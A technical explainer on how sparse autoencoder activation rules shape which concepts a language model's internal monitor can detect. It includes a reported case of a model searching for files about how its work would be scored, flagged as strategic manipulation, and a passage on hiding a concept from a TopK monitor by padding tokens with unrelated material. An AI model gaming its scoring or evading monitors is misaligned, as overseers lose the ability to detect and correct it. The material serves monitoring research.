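# How Activation Functions and Sparsity Rules in Sparse Autoencoders Decide Which Concepts Can Be Monitored

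## Reading concepts from a model's activations with a sparse dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network, usually a language model, as a short list of active entries called latents. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one concept a person could name, such as French text or an attempt to deceive. If a latent does this for a concept that matters to safety, a developer can monitor it while the model runs and raise an alarm when it becomes active. SAE designs differ mainly in their activation rule, which sets most latents to zero. If the rule sets the latent for a concept to zero, the monitor misses that concept even when the language model represents it clearly.

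### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, called the token's activation. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that many experiments still use, an activation has 768 numbers.

The individual numbers are hard to interpret. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, and a single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated concepts. Most interpretability work therefore looks at directions instead. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has a fixed direction d in the space of activations, and an activation x is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the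 concepts present:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here a₁ is the strength of concept 1 on this token. We can estimate it with the inner product of x and d₁, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds only in some settings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that fits it poorly, in which some models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which requires a plane rather than a single direction.

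An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. In superposition, a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. The overlap causes interference, because an inner product with one direction also picks up part of every overlapping concept that is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows this tradeoff in small trained networks. When concepts were rarely absent, a network with two dimensions stored only the two most important concepts, using one dimension for each. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four concepts in two pairs, with the two concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

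Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two independent concepts, each present with probability p, share a single number h. Concept 1 adds 1 to h and concept 2 subtracts 1. A ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, recovers concept 1 from h and concept 2 from −h. It fails only when both concepts are present, because h is then 0, as it is when neither is present. At p = 0.01 that happens on one token in 10,000, and the ReLU accounts for about 99% of the variance of each concept. The best linear estimate accounts for 50%, however rare the concepts are. Two rare concepts can therefore share a number with little error if a nonlinear function recovers them.

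The idea that large language models store concepts in superposition is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, because dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even without superposition. Researchers nonetheless design SAEs for superposition, with more latents than an activation has dimensions.

### The sparse autoencoder

For GPT-2 small, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Whatever the size, the computation has three steps:

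u = W(x − b) + c

z = rule(u)

x̂ = Dz + b

The vector b is a fixed offset learned in training. Each row of the matrix W is a pattern to compare with x − b, and c holds one constant per latent, so u contains one score per latent, called its pre-activation. The activation rule turns these scores into the readings z, nearly all of which are zero. Each column of D is one latent's decoder direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. The reconstruction of the activation, x̂, is b plus the sum of the decoder directions, each multiplied by its reading. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms in vision-language models that look for hazards on building sites, uses exactly this form. Leask and colleagues do not subtract b, which changes little because W(x − b) + c equals Wx plus a different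 constant.

Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the following loss small on average over a large collection of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The squared error penalises poor reconstruction. The sparsity term S(z) penalises using many latents or large readings, and λ sets its weight. Rules that directly cap the number of active latents don't need this term. Trainers usually also fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could shrink every reading and lengthen every direction to compensate, which would lower a penalty on the size of the readings without making the code sparser.

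This loss uses no labels. A concept gets a latent only if that improves the tradeoff between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, regardless of how important the concept is to a safety team.

Five activation rules are in common use. ReLU with an L1 penalty keeps every positive pre-activation, zeroes the rest, and adds a loss term proportional to the sum of the readings. A Gated SAE computes one score to determine whether a latent fires and another to set the size of its reading, and penalises only the firing score. JumpReLU keeps a pre-activation only if it exceeds a threshold that training sets separately for each latent. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token. BatchTopK keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole batch of tokens, k per token on average, and after training uses one fixed threshold instead.

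Under all five rules, a latent fires when its reading is above zero. The average number of latents that fire per token is the dictionary's L0. The building-site study set k = 32 in a TopK SAE with four times as many latents as the activation has numbers, so at most 32 latents could fire on any one activation. A dead latent is one that never fires on the data examined. Causes can include a poor starting point and too strong a penalty. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial activations with known concepts, treats dead latents as wasted capacity. But whether a latent counts as dead depends on the sample. A latent for something that appears once in ten million tokens will probably look dead in a test on one million.

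### A latent as an alarm

A monitor has to use readings on single tokens to classify a whole message. The simplest way is to flag the message if the latent's largest reading on any token is above zero. Suppose a test set has 1,000 labelled messages, 50 of them harmful, and the latent fires on 30 of the harmful messages and 10 of the harmless ones.

| | Latent fires | Latent silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
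| Harmful | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Harmless | 10 | 940 | 950 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that set off the alarm, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. *SynthSAEBench* scores every latent this way and adds F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.67. A concept counts as readable when one latent, or a small known set of latents, detects it with stated precision and recall. For a set, *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a case as caught if at least one of the selected latents fires on it.

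A latent's precision is usually lower on live traffic than on a test set because harmful messages are much rarer there. If 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, and the latent fires on harmful and harmless messages at the same rates as before, it still catches 600 of the harmful ones, a recall of 60%. But it also fires on about 10,500 harmless messages, so only about 5% of its alarms are correct.

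The operator can raise the alarm level above zero so that only large readings count, which normally gives up some recall for better precision. But a monitor that works from readings can't lower the level to catch the 20 harmful messages that the latent missed. Their reading is exactly zero, the same as for the 940 harmless messages on which the latent was also inactive, so no alarm level can separate the two groups. Their pre-activations may well have differed, but the activation rule set them all to zero. The rule therefore limits each latent's recall before anyone chooses an alarm level.

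The AI developer Anthropic described a working monitor of this kind in its April 2026 system card (a published safety assessment) for the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used an automated pipeline to find latents for a list of concepts, including deception and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task). It sampled transcripts from training, took each latent's largest reading on each transcript, and flagged transcripts where this reading was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. In one flagged episode, a latent for "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched for files about how its work would be scored.

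An alarm level at the 99th percentile flags about one ordinary transcript in a hundred for every latent on the list, so much depended on the filtering afterwards. A Claude-based pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where a latent had fired for an uninteresting reason, and people then reviewed the most worrying groups. This filtering improves precision, but it cannot measure recall, which requires labelled cases that include the ones no latent flagged. There are other ways to read a model's internals besides latents. For example, the white-box analysis in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 used natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description.

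### Four ways a concept goes unread

A recall of 60% does not explain why the other 20 messages got through, and the remedy depends on the reason.

The dictionary may have no latent for the concept. Leask and colleagues looked for such gaps by training dictionaries of different sizes on the same activations and moving latents between them. Some latents in the larger dictionary had no close counterpart in the smaller one, and adding them tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction because they carried information it had missed. An earlier study they cite found latents for particular chemical elements in a large dictionary but not in a smaller one. When a concept has no latent, any part of it that the other latents fail to reconstruct ends up in the reconstruction error, where a monitor that watches readings will not detect it.

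In other cases a suitable latent exists but does not fire when the concept is weak. A veiled threat, for example, might produce a smaller pre-activation than a blunt one, small enough that the activation rule sets it to zero. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), which tested SAE latents as concept detectors on images and text, suggests only as a plausible explanation of its results that the sparsity penalty suppresses weak responses and shrinks those that survive. This failure is easy to overlook because precision can be excellent, and anyone who checks the latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly will see only good examples.

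A latent can also fail to activate when its concept is present, even if its decoder direction closely matches that concept. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Bal (2026) on artificial data with 22 known concepts, each of which had a latent with a closely matching direction. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 latents never activated when their concept was present. In a deliberately degraded dictionary, as many as 17 never did.

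The concept may also be spread over many latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active on any coloured shape, or nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active. The sparsity term favours the nine-latent dictionary, which has no single latent for "blue". A monitor for blue things would have to watch the latents for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles, because each alone would have low recall. Real dictionaries can split a concept less neatly. Shi and colleagues describe a yes-or-no property of sentences in GPT-2 small that is split across at least ten latents, most of which fire on small, separate groups of prompts with no evident theme.

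A concept can also be spread unevenly across latents. In absorption, a general latent fires on most examples of its concept but not on those where a more specific latent fires instead. One dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, had a latent for words that begin with S. It agreed fairly well with a classifier trained to detect such words (F1 of 0.81), but it did not fire on "short", which had its own latent. Sparsity rules explain why absorption happens. If two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are both present at strength 1, two separate latents reconstruct the activation with readings that sum to 2. A single latent that points along the combined direction reconstructs it just as exactly with one reading of √2, about 1.41. Using the single latent gives a smaller L1 penalty, and under TopK it frees one of the k places for another latent.

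Precision falls when a latent fires on something besides its concept, as with the 10 harmless messages in the example. One cause is a dictionary with too few latents. According to work that Shi and colleagues review, such a dictionary can lower its reconstruction error by merging concepts that tend to occur together into one latent. If threats and swearing often appeared in the same messages, a merged latent would raise an alarm at swearing alone. Even a latent that accurately tracks deception as a topic may be a poor sign that the model is deceiving anyone. The alarms that Anthropic discarded included cases where the model was only reading about a concept or writing a story with a character who invoked it.

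### Checking that the concept is there

All four failures can occur only when the activations contain the concept. If the model never learned the concept, or represents it only at another layer, no dictionary for this layer, with any activation rule, can make it readable.

The usual check is a linear probe. One collects activations from examples with and without the concept, labels them, and fits a vector w and a constant v so that w·x + v is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. One then tests the fit on held-out examples. The probe uses the whole activation and is trained without a sparsity term or a reconstruction loss. Suppose a probe detects 45 of the 50 harmful messages in the example, again with 10 false alarms. The latent missed at least 15 of those 45. The model's activations for those messages contain information about the concept that the latent does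 not capture. If no small, known set of other latents captures it either, the concept is a blind spot of the dictionary.

The main reason to train a dictionary is that it can reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for, whereas a probe needs a named concept and labels for it. Shi and colleagues also point out that many properties are linearly readable even in randomly initialised networks, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses the concept. This matters less when the probe serves as an alarm than when it is used to explain the model's behaviour.

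A concept can be present even when its score is low. In the example where two concepts share one number, the best straight-line estimate recovered only half the variance of a concept that a ReLU could read almost perfectly. A yes-or-no probe would do better there because its cut-off is a nonlinear step, and h exceeds one half exactly when concept 1 is present alone. But a single cut-off fails when the inputs that contain the concept sit in the middle of a direction, with other inputs on both sides. A more flexible classifier might still find the concept.

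## What each activation rule does to strong, weak and negative signals

When a probe detects a concept that the matching latent misses, the latent's pre-activation may still have contained the information before the activation rule set the output to zero. With the dictionary held fixed, a short calculation using only the pre-activations shows which of them each rule removes.

### One problem behind the rules

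Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive the common rules from sparse coding, an older problem in which the dictionary D is fixed and one looks for the readings z that minimise

½‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z)

for each activation x. R is a penalty that favours readings of zero. A standard method for this problem, proximal gradient descent, repeats two steps. It moves the readings in the direction that lowers the squared error, and then replaces them with nearby values that have a lower penalty. Starting from z = 0 with a step of size 1, the first move gives the inner product of x − b with every decoder direction. An SAE goes through the two steps once and stops. It also learns its own matrix W and constants c instead of taking them from D and b, which makes up for some of the accuracy lost by stopping early.

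The scores after the first step are the pre-activations. The activation rule is the second step, and for a single latent with pre-activation u it solves a problem with one unknown:

minimise ½(u − z)² + penalty(z), with z ≥ 0

Suppose the penalty is λz, proportional to the reading. For positive z the slope of the total is z − u + λ, so the minimum lies at z = u − λ if that is above zero, and at z = 0 if it is not:

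z = max(u − λ, 0)

This is ReLU with an L1 penalty. It sets every score below λ to zero and reduces every score above λ by the same amount, which is called shrinkage. λ does not appear in the activation rule of a trained ReLU SAE because training can lower the constant c instead, with the same result.

An L0 penalty is a flat charge of λ for any reading above zero. Once a latent fires, a smaller reading saves nothing, so the best reading is u itself. Staying silent costs ½u² in squared error, and firing costs λ. Firing is therefore cheaper for positive scores with ½u² > λ:

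z = u if u > √(2λ), and z = 0 otherwise

This is JumpReLU with a threshold of √(2λ). Replacing the penalty with a limit of k active latents gives TopK. Each latent that fires with z = u reduces the error by ½u², so keeping the k largest positive scores unchanged minimizes the error.

Suppose four latents have pre-activations u = (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −2.5) on a token, and λ = 0.5. The L1 rule gives (2.5, 0.7, 0, 0). The L0 rule, which has a threshold of 1.0, gives (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0). TopK with k = 1 gives (3.0, 0, 0, 0).

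At this λ, the L1 rule sets scores below 0.5 to zero and the L0 rule sets scores below 1.0 to zero, so a weak signal of 0.8 reads 0.3 under L1 and zero under L0. But λ penalizes each unit of reading under L1 and each firing under L0, so the same λ gives different thresholds, and this result doesn't make JumpReLU inherently worse at weak signals. When λ is above 2, the L1 rule has the higher threshold. A fairer comparison gives both rules the same threshold. For the L1 rule to remove everything below 1.0, λ has to be 1.0, and the strong signal of 3.0 then reads only 2.0. Removing more weak scores with an L1 penalty therefore makes the strong ones less accurate.

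Most SAE training losses omit the factor ½, which makes the shrinkage λ/2 and the JumpReLU threshold √λ but doesn't change the argument.

### Separating the decision to fire from the size of the reading

The problem with ReLU is that it uses the same number to decide whether a latent fires and as the zero point for measuring how strongly it fires. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) illustrates this with an imagined concept that is present half of the time. When the concept is present, the latent's score varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. When it is absent, interference from other concepts makes the score vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

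A ReLU that starts at 0 measures the concept accurately but fires on half of the inputs that lack it. Moving the start to 1 cuts these false firings to 16% and still catches 98% of the inputs with the concept, but a score of 2 now produces an output of 1. Doubling every output corrects the average case but not the others, since a score of 1.5 then produces 1 and a score of 2.5 produces 3. A rule with a jump avoids this error because it fires only above 1 but outputs the full score.

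The Gated SAE gets this jump by computing two scores for each latent:

gate = W_gate(x − b) + c_gate

size = W_mag(x − b) + c_mag

The latent fires if its gate score is positive, and its reading is then the positive part of its size score. Tying the weights, so that each row of W_mag is a positive multiple eʳ of the same row of W_gate, avoids doubling the encoder. The two scores then measure the same direction and differ only in scale and constant, so the gate score is positive exactly when the size score exceeds c_mag − eʳc_gate. A tied Gated SAE therefore computes the same function as a JumpReLU SAE with that threshold.

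The two designs differ in how they learn the threshold. A yes-or-no gate has no slope, so gradient descent couldn't reduce a penalty on the number of open gates. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead put an L1 penalty on the positive part of the gate scores. That penalty alone would close every gate, so they add an auxiliary loss, which measures how well the positive gate scores would reconstruct the activation if they served as readings. This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate scores can't distort the dictionary. When they let the auxiliary loss update the decoder, reconstruction at a given sparsity got worse. The auxiliary loss adds about 50% to the computation in each training step.

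For a fixed dictionary, minimizing the penalty and the auxiliary loss together is the same as solving the L1 problem, so the gate scores follow the soft rule and the gate opens at λ. The size score has no penalty, so it can equal the full signal. With λ = 0.5, the weak signal of 0.8 would read 0.8 under this design, compared with 0.3 under plain L1 and 0 under the L0 penalty.

### Shrinkage in trained dictionaries

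The 2024 papers that proposed Gated and TopK SAEs for language models both measured shrinkage in trained dictionaries. For the Gated SAE, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a ratio γ, defined so that dividing all reconstructions by γ minimises their squared error. An unbiased dictionary has γ = 1, and shrinkage makes γ smaller. On activations from layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a Google model with 7 billion parameters, they found:

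| Training | L0 | γ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 10.4 | 0.773 |
| ReLU with L1 | 21.3 | 0.824 |
| ReLU with L1 | 46.4 | 0.874 |
| Gated | 10.0 | 1.003 |
| Gated | 28.0 | 0.997 |
| Gated | 67.3 | 1.013 |

At an L0 of about 10, the L1 dictionary's reconstructions were 23% too small, and the bias grew with the penalty, as the formula predicts. Some L1 runs on the same activations did not follow this pattern. One had a γ above 2, but fewer than 10% of its latents were alive, so that run had probably gone wrong in other ways.

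Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested for shrinkage differently. They ran a trained encoder, froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, and searched for the positive readings that best reconstructed each activation. In ReLU dictionaries, these readings were larger on average than the encoder's own. In TopK dictionaries, the differences were smaller and had no consistent direction.

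These measurements are now mostly of historical interest. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art, and neither uses an L1 penalty.

Shrinkage also matters less for monitoring than for reconstruction. Subtracting the same amount from all of a latent's readings leaves their order unchanged, so an alarm on that latent can catch the same messages if its alarm level is lowered. Shrinkage matters more for monitors that use one alarm level for many latents or compare latents with each other, because it removes a larger share of weak signals. In the worked example, the score of 3.0 lost a sixth of its value and the score of 1.2 lost more than 40%. But lowering the alarm level can't recover scores that fell below the threshold, so the position of the threshold matters more than shrinkage.

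### How JumpReLU learns its thresholds

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train each threshold θ directly against an L0 penalty in *Jumping Ahead*. This is difficult because a tiny change in θ changes the loss on a token only if the token's score lies exactly at θ, so the slope of the loss with respect to θ is zero on practically every token.

The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, because raising θ silences the few tokens whose scores were just above it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out the slope of this average:

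slope = (mean benefit of firing at θ − λ) × density of scores at θ

The benefit is the drop in squared error when the latent fires on a token whose score equals θ. In practice, a straight-through estimator approximates the slope. It computes the true jump when the SAE runs but treats it as a steep ramp when computing gradients. The ramp has a width of 0.001 for activations scaled to an average squared length of 1. Only tokens whose scores fall within the ramp move the threshold. A wider ramp would give less noisy but more biased estimates.

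The L0 penalty gives no gradient to the encoder and decoder weights, so only the reconstruction loss trains them, and the thresholds alone control sparsity. An L1 penalty does give the encoder weights a gradient.

Gradient descent lowers θ when the mean benefit exceeds λ and raises it when the mean benefit is smaller. If a latent's direction doesn't overlap with any other, firing at θ removes θ² of squared error, so the threshold settles at √λ for every such latent, matching the algebra above. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, but a concept doesn't get a lower one just because the language model represents it faintly.

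Interference can push a threshold higher. Suppose a fraction q of the tokens with scores at θ contain the concept, and firing on them removes θ² of error. On the other tokens, the score comes entirely from overlapping concepts that other latents already reconstruct, so firing adds θ² of error. The mean benefit is then θ²(2q − 1), which can reach λ only if q is more than one half. In this simplified case, the threshold settles only where a token scoring at the threshold is more likely than not to contain the concept.

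This makes rare concepts harder to detect. When the imagined concept above is present on half of all inputs, q passes one half at a score of 1.17, and a latent with that threshold fires on 95% of the inputs with the concept. If the concept is present on only 5% of inputs and everything else stays the same, q passes one half at 2.14, and the latent fires on 39% of them. At 1%, q never reaches one half. A real encoder can adjust its weights to reduce the interference, so these figures show the direction of the effect but not its likely size. A safety team might accept nine false alarms for every harmful message caught, but the training loss doesn't reflect that preference.

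Small readings are often noise, which is a good reason to remove them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note in the Gated paper that strong readings of a latent tend to fit one concept, while readings near zero fit it poorly. Gao and colleagues found something similar using an automated method that describes each latent by simple word patterns. For dictionaries of the same size and similar L0, the patterns predicted a share of firings more than 1.5 times as large in TopK dictionaries as in ReLU dictionaries, with slightly lower precision. They took this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious firings. A threshold that removes mostly noise makes a latent easier to interpret and its alarms more reliable, but it also removes any weak, genuine examples mixed in with the noise.

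### A budget for each token or for the whole batch

TopK's threshold varies from token to token because it depends on the other latents' pre-activations. For example, on a second token with weaker signals than the earlier one, the same four latents have pre-activations (0.9, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2).

| Rule | Busy token (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −2.5) | Quiet token (0.9, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1, λ = 0.5 | (2.5, 0.7, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) |
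| Gated, gate opens at 0.5 | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.0 | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| TopK, k = 1 | (3.0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0, 0) |
| BatchTopK, average of 1 | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

TopK with k = 1 keeps the highest score on each token, here 3.0 and 0.9. It discards a score of 1.2, though that is larger than 0.9, because it is on the same token as the 3.0. BatchTopK keeps the same average number of scores per token but chooses the largest across both tokens, which are 3.0 and 1.2. The other token therefore gets no readings.

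The shared budget gives the better reconstruction, because keeping 1.2 removes 1.44 of squared error and keeping 0.9 removes only 0.81. A monitor can miss secondary concepts under TopK when many concepts are active on the same token, and faint concepts under BatchTopK even when little else is active. For example, TopK may drop a hint of deception in a passage that is also full of code, names and legal terms. In real dictionaries k is closer to 32 than 1, so the concepts most at risk under TopK are those that rank thirty-third or lower on a token. A monitor that takes the largest reading in a whole message has many chances to detect a concept, since the concept only has to survive on one token.

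TopK keeps only the highest-scoring latents on each token, so someone could in principle hide a concept from a TopK monitor by adding unrelated material that strongly activates other latents on the same tokens. With a fixed threshold, added material can hide the concept only if it lowers the score of the concept's own latent below the threshold.

Gao and colleagues list TopK's fixed count as a limitation and suggest constraining the average instead. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) did this by keeping the n × k largest scores in a batch of n tokens, with n set to 4,096. In a BatchTopK dictionary, the number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. The tokens with very few were mostly the special marker that opens each text, where the activation contains little information. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK reconstructed activations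 better than TopK and JumpReLU at the sparsity levels compared.

A deployed monitor's readings must not depend on which other tokens are in the batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest positive reading in each of many batches and average these values. They use this average as a single fixed threshold for all latents, so the dictionary then runs as a JumpReLU SAE. If the threshold is 1.2, a latent's score of 1.1 gives a reading of zero on any token.

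In the table, BatchTopK and JumpReLU give identical readings because they solve the same problem. JumpReLU fixes the penalty λ for each active latent, which determines how many latents are active, while BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents and so implies a penalty. Here any threshold between 0.9 and 1.2 would keep exactly two scores, which corresponds to a λ between about 0.41 and 0.72. Trained versions can still differ, since JumpReLU's thresholds can diverge where latents overlap, while BatchTopK applies the same threshold to every latent.

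### Changing the rule after training

If a threshold hides weak signals, an operator might hope to lower it later without retraining the dictionary. Gao and colleagues tested this kind of change by training SAEs with one activation rule, replacing it with another, and measuring the reconstruction error.

For dictionaries trained with TopK, raising k slightly above its training value continued to reduce the error, but raising it further increased the error substantially. The researchers describe this as overfitting to k. A likely reason is that a latent outside the top k on a token has no effect on the reconstruction there, so training never corrects its score for that token. These low scores may contain information about the concept, but they are not calibrated measurements of it.

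A fixed threshold worked as well as TopK as long as the average number of active latents stayed below the training k. Above that, it did worse than a larger k. Both problems largely disappeared when Gao and colleagues trained on two budgets at once, adding one-eighth of the loss at 4k to the loss at k, though reconstruction at k became slightly worse. An operator who expects to want more sensitivity later could therefore train this way.

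ReLU dictionaries were more flexible. A fixed threshold and a fixed count gave almost the same error at every sparsity level. In some cases, training with a weak L1 penalty and then applying TopK or a threshold worked better than training with a stronger penalty. The algebra suggests this is because a weak penalty causes little shrinkage, and the later cut removes small scores without changing the large ones.

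All of these tests measured reconstruction, but a monitor has to detect concepts. A score that is useless for rebuilding an activation could still separate harmful messages from harmless ones. To check whether their dictionaries contained latents for 61 known yes-or-no properties, Gao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each latent's pre-activation and kept the best one for each property. TopK dictionaries generally scored better than ReLU dictionaries, and the scores first rose and then fell as k increased. Since the classifier used pre-activations, these results don't measure recall lost to the activation rule. They do suggest a simple remedy: a monitor for known concepts could base its alarm on the pre-activation instead of the rule's output.

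### Negative scores

All five rules turn the −2.5 in the example into zero. When readings cannot be negative, 0 is the closest allowed reading to any negative score, whatever the penalty or budget. But −2.5 is the second-largest score by absolute value, and discarding it leaves a squared error of 6.25, more than four times the error from discarding the 1.2.

TopK ranks scores by signed value, so −2.5 comes last. It could still select a negative score in principle, so Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU inside TopK to guarantee non-negative readings. They found that the ReLU made no visible difference to training because the k largest scores are almost always positive.

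The loss matters when a direction has a meaningful concept at each end. Zhu and colleagues give the examples of male and female, and positive and negative sentiment. A dictionary with non-negative readings needs two latents for such an axis, with opposite encoder patterns and decoder directions. On the token above, the second latent would have a score of +2.5 and fire normally. It takes up an extra place in the dictionary but needn't raise L0, because an activation cannot lie towards both ends at once.

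A dictionary could also cover the axis with one latent by moving the offset b to one end. If b includes −2.5 times the direction, the latent's value is 0 for an activation at that end, 2.5 for a neutral one, and perhaps 5 for one at the other end. But the latent would fire on every neutral token, which a sparsity rule discourages, so two latents are a better fit when most text is neutral.

Training may produce a latent for only one end of an axis, leaving the concept at the other end without its own. A monitor might then have a latent for "honest" but none for "dishonest", even if the language model represents the two as opposites on one axis. An inactive "honest" latent would be only weak evidence of dishonesty, because it is also inactive on all neutral text.

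The non-negativity constraint can keep unrelated concepts separate, although Zhu and colleagues treat it as a defect that fragments concepts. In the toy networks that store two unrelated concepts in opposite directions, ReLU separates them only because it discards the negative side. A single latent that took both positive and negative values would cover both concepts, and anyone who labelled it from its positive examples would misread its negative ones. Ordinary interference also produces negative scores, so a large negative score isn't always evidence for an opposite concept.

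Removing the condition z ≥ 0 from the TopK problem gives AbsTopK, which keeps the k largest scores by absolute value and preserves their signs. Zhu and colleagues then tested it in trained dictionaries. With k = 2, AbsTopK turns the example into (3.0, 0, 0, −2.5), whereas TopK gives (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0). On this token, AbsTopK keeps the −2.5 but loses the secondary signal of 1.2.

### Which directions training learns

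The calculations so far treated the pre-activations u as fixed. In practice, the activation rule also shapes the dictionary during training, which changes the pre-activations the rule is later applied to. We can't predict this change from calculations that hold u fixed.

Better encoder and decoder directions can improve on a ReLU SAE more than removing shrinkage does. In the Gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a finished ReLU dictionary for a one-layer model, froze its directions, and trained only a new scale and shift for each latent's readings. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to a Gated SAE, so most of the improvement came from better directions. Gao and colleagues optimised the readings of ReLU dictionaries directly, which also closed only part of the gap to TopK.

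However, a dictionary can reconstruct activations better even when its directions match the concepts less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 concepts with known, perpendicular directions and correlated appearances, with 11 concepts present on average. They compared two BatchTopK dictionaries restricted to an L0 of 5. One was constructed to be correct, with one latent per concept, and had a mean squared error of 4.88. The other was trained in the ordinary way and had an error of 2.73, but its latents mixed correlated concepts together.

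Because only five latents could fire where eleven concepts were present, training did better by having each latent carry parts of several concepts. In a smaller case with five concepts, training started from the correct dictionary and L0 was set to 1.8, just below the true average of 2, but training still moved the latents away from the correct directions. Four latents each picked up a component of a fifth concept that tended to appear alongside their own. When the fifth concept instead tended to be absent when theirs were present, they picked up a negative component of it.

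## Which shapes of concept each rule can separate: a geometric theory and its tests

A latent can fire only in part of activation space, and its activation rule limits the shape of that part. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that a concept gets a reliable latent only if the arrangement of its examples fits such a shape. If they are right, switching rules could reveal some concepts and hide others, even with perfect training.

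### From projection sets to firing regions

Every rule maps the pre-activations to a restricted set of readings. Hindupur and colleagues call this the projection set, because ReLU and TopK both choose the point in it that is nearest to the pre-activations. ReLU's set contains every combination of non-negative readings, and TopK's contains only those with at most k readings above zero. With two latents, ReLU's set is the upper-right quarter of a plane, and TopK's set for k = 1 is the two half-lines along the edges of that quarter. Pre-activations of (3.0, 1.2) are already in ReLU's set, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, while TopK with k = 1 moves them to (3.0, 0). JumpReLU adds a ReLU shifted by the threshold θ to θ times a step function, which is a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones.

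A latent's receptive field is the set of activations on which it fires. A ReLU latent fires when w·x plus a constant is positive, so its receptive field is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If activations had only two dimensions, the boundary would be a straight line. JumpReLU's threshold moves the boundary but doesn't bend it, so its latents also fire on half-spaces.

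A TopK latent fires when fewer than k other latents score higher. Doubling x − b doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the direction from b to the activation x matters. In two dimensions with k = 1, each latent's receptive field, the region where it fires, is a wedge with its point at b. In more dimensions the wedge becomes a hyperpyramid, and with a larger k the receptive field is a union of hyperpyramids.

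The wedge result assumes that latents have no individual constants c. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) analysed TopK SAEs with such constants and found a more general geometry. Each latent has a centre and a weight, and the ranking depends on the activation's squared distance to each centre minus that latent's weight. If each latent's constant is −½ times the squared length of its pattern w, the latent whose pattern is nearest to the activation scores highest. A TopK SAE with free constants can therefore separate concepts by distance as well as by angle.

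### Nonlinear separability and dimension

Two properties of concepts determine how well these shapes fit. A concept is nonlinearly separable if some boundary separates it from the others, but no flat boundary does. For example, if three clusters of points sit at the corners of a triangle and a fourth sits inside it, any straight line that has the inner cluster on one side also has at least one corner cluster on that side. A ReLU latent that catches the inner cluster therefore also raises false alarms.

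The other property is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent quantities needed to locate an example within its concept. In a plane, the examples of one concept might lie along a line segment, which has dimension one, while those of another might fill a disc, which has dimension two. A single decoder direction can reconstruct variation along the segment but not across the disc.

Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier work that found truth along a single direction and days of the week in a plane, as evidence that concepts in real models differ in dimension. They also cite Pan and colleagues (2025) for safety-relevant features with several axes, such as refusal, hypothetical narrative and role-playing. A latent aligned with one axis of refusal could miss refusals that vary along another, but no experiment in *Projecting Assumptions* tests this.

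Their theory gives the following compatibility table:

| Rule | Handles nonlinear separability | Handles differing dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | Yes |
| JumpReLU | No | Yes |
| TopK | Partly, if concepts differ by angle | No |

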